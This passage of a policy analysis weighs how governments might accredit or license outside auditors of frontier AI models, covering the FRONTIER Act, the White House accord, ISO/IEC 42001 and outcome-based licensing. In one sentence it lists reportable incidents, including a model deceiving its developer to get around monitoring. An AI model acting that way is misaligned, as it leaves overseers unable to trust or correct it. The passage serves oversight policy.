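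The California approach rewards a developer for getting a certificate, while the FRONTIER Act would penalize a very large developer for not hiring an IVO. Protection from lawsuits would give developers another reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

The July federal bill would probably have overridden much of this state activity, because it barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits of catastrophic risk, explicitly including accreditation requirements. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year limit on such state laws in the June draft, but the July bill set no end date. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three bills now under discussion overrides stronger state laws. A developer could therefore face a federal IVO and a state auditor that use different methods, and regulators would need a way to compare their results.

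### The White House accord

The six companies that have agreed to hire safety auditors by 31 December first accepted outside assessment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that President Trump published the accord on 29 September 2026 and that its commitments are voluntary.

The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the response. Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise of outside assessment with either a year of work by a skilled team or a short review by a firm that had never tested a frontier model.

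On 3 December the companies and the leaders of the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies had only 28 days to hire auditors. Stan adds that the board reviews are set for January.

With so little time, the companies will probably choose firms they already know. They could still publish each auditor's name, qualifications, scope of work and business ties to the company. The accord apparently does not require them to publish this information, but publishing it would let outsiders see how much the six audits differ.

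### The accreditation that already exists

One kind of AI certification already uses accreditation. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An accreditation body such as ANAB checks that a certification company is competent and impartial. The certification company then audits an AI developer and issues a certificate if the developer meets the standard. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification companies.

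Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, one of these companies. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001.

An auditor for this standard checks whether the developer has AI policies, assigns responsibility for them, assesses risks and effects on people, does internal audits, and corrects problems. The auditor reviews documents and interviews staff to see whether the developer follows its own procedures.

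The standard does not require the auditor to test how well a model can hack or how easily a user can get past its filters, and it sets no limit on either. Suppose two certified developers properly test their newest models, and one model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks while the other completes 80%. Both developers could keep their certificates, as long as each had assessed the risk and handled it according to its procedures. The certificate is useful evidence that a company is organised, but a regulator could not use it to compare the two models.

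Some private schemes do include technical tests. Desai describes a new service from the company AIUC and the AICPA, an American accountants' association. It combines an examination of a company's controls with a certificate for AI agents, which the certifiers retest every three months. That is frequent for an audit, but a developer releasing models as fast as Google did this autumn would release about seven between tests.

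### Is it too early to accredit evaluators?

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the UK government considered certifying the people who do AI assurance, certifying their methods, and accrediting the firms they work for. "AI assurance" is the British term for checking whether an AI system is trustworthy and giving others the evidence. The government judged accreditation premature because an accreditation body needs agreed standards to assess firms against, and those for AI assurance were not mature enough. It preferred to start with the people, and planned a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills they need.

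NVLAP likewise needs written methods before it can start a programme. But the British judgement covered the whole field, including hiring software and medical tools. A narrower programme might be ready sooner, because a test in which software checks whether a model has solved a hacking challenge needs far less agreement than a fairness audit.

In the United States, the VET AI Act, first introduced by Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito in 2024, would have the government study how to approve AI evaluators before setting up a scheme. NIST would write voluntary guidelines for testing AI systems, covering tests by the companies that make them and by outside evaluators. A committee would recommend what qualifications evaluators should have. The Commerce Department would also study the organisations that do this work and consider whether an existing programme such as NVLAP could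 accredit them.

The steps are in a sensible order, because the guidelines would come before anyone tried to assess evaluators against them. But developers are already hiring auditors, and this process would be slow because Congress or an agency would still have to decide whether to act on the study's advice.

### Judging evaluators by their results

Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act because under it the government would judge verifiers by their results. The government would set one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Verifiers would compete to find the best way of checking whether it is met, and the government would revoke the licence of any whose work did not "hold up in the field". Congress would not have to write into law a testing method that might be out of date within months.

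The argument about speed is a good one. If a law had required a particular benchmark in 2024, developers might still be reporting scores on questions that nearly every frontier model now answers correctly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could replace outdated tests and would risk its licence if it did not.

Outcomes are a poor guide to who is competent, however, when the outcome that matters is rare. Suppose models checked by a careful verifier have a 0.5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and models checked by a careless one have a 2% chance. Each verifier looks after ten models for a year. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is

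careful: (1 − 0.005)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 95%

careless: (1 − 0.02)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 82%

Both verifiers would probably have a clean record for the year. If an official first thought a verifier was equally likely to be careful or careless, that record would lower the official's estimate of the chance that it was careless only from 50% to about 46%. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it would come only after the harm was done.

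The bill would let the Under Secretary find that a verified model "failed to achieve" acceptable mitigation even if nobody has been hurt. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Such incidents should be more common than catastrophes and would give quicker feedback. But the Under Secretary would need another way of testing the model to decide whether an incident showed that the verifier's work was poor, so licensing by outcome would work better with a government reference test.

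Others want the government to set the safety requirements itself. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute ask for binding standards written by the government instead of AI companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The letter calls voluntary commitments to transparency a step forward, but says companies decide how far those commitments go. It does not discuss licensing by outcome.

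The July bill would meet part of this request, because it makes audits compulsory and has the government define acceptable mitigation. But the definition is so broad that each IVO would have to decide what it meant for a particular model, so two IVOs could reach different verdicts on the same safeguards. Detailed federal minimum requirements would make such disagreements less likely, but also remove some of the flexibility that Fathom values.

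Desai argues that accreditation can help verify an assessor's competence and impartiality. Schellman sells accredited services and would gain business if the government agreed. Still, no matter who recommends it, accreditation can reveal a poor evaluator before anyone relies on the evaluator's work.

Accreditation also does not have to prescribe a single method. NVLAP lets calibration laboratories choose their own methods. An AI scheme could likewise let evaluators design their own harnesses, then have them show on some common tasks that the harnesses work.

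Such a comparison can catch an ordinary mistake early, as it did in the 2024 pilot, when Singapore's first mathematics score was too low. If a licensed IVO made a similar mistake when measuring a dangerous ability, it would understate what the model could do. Under the FRONTIER Act, the mistake might not be found until another assessment or an incident.
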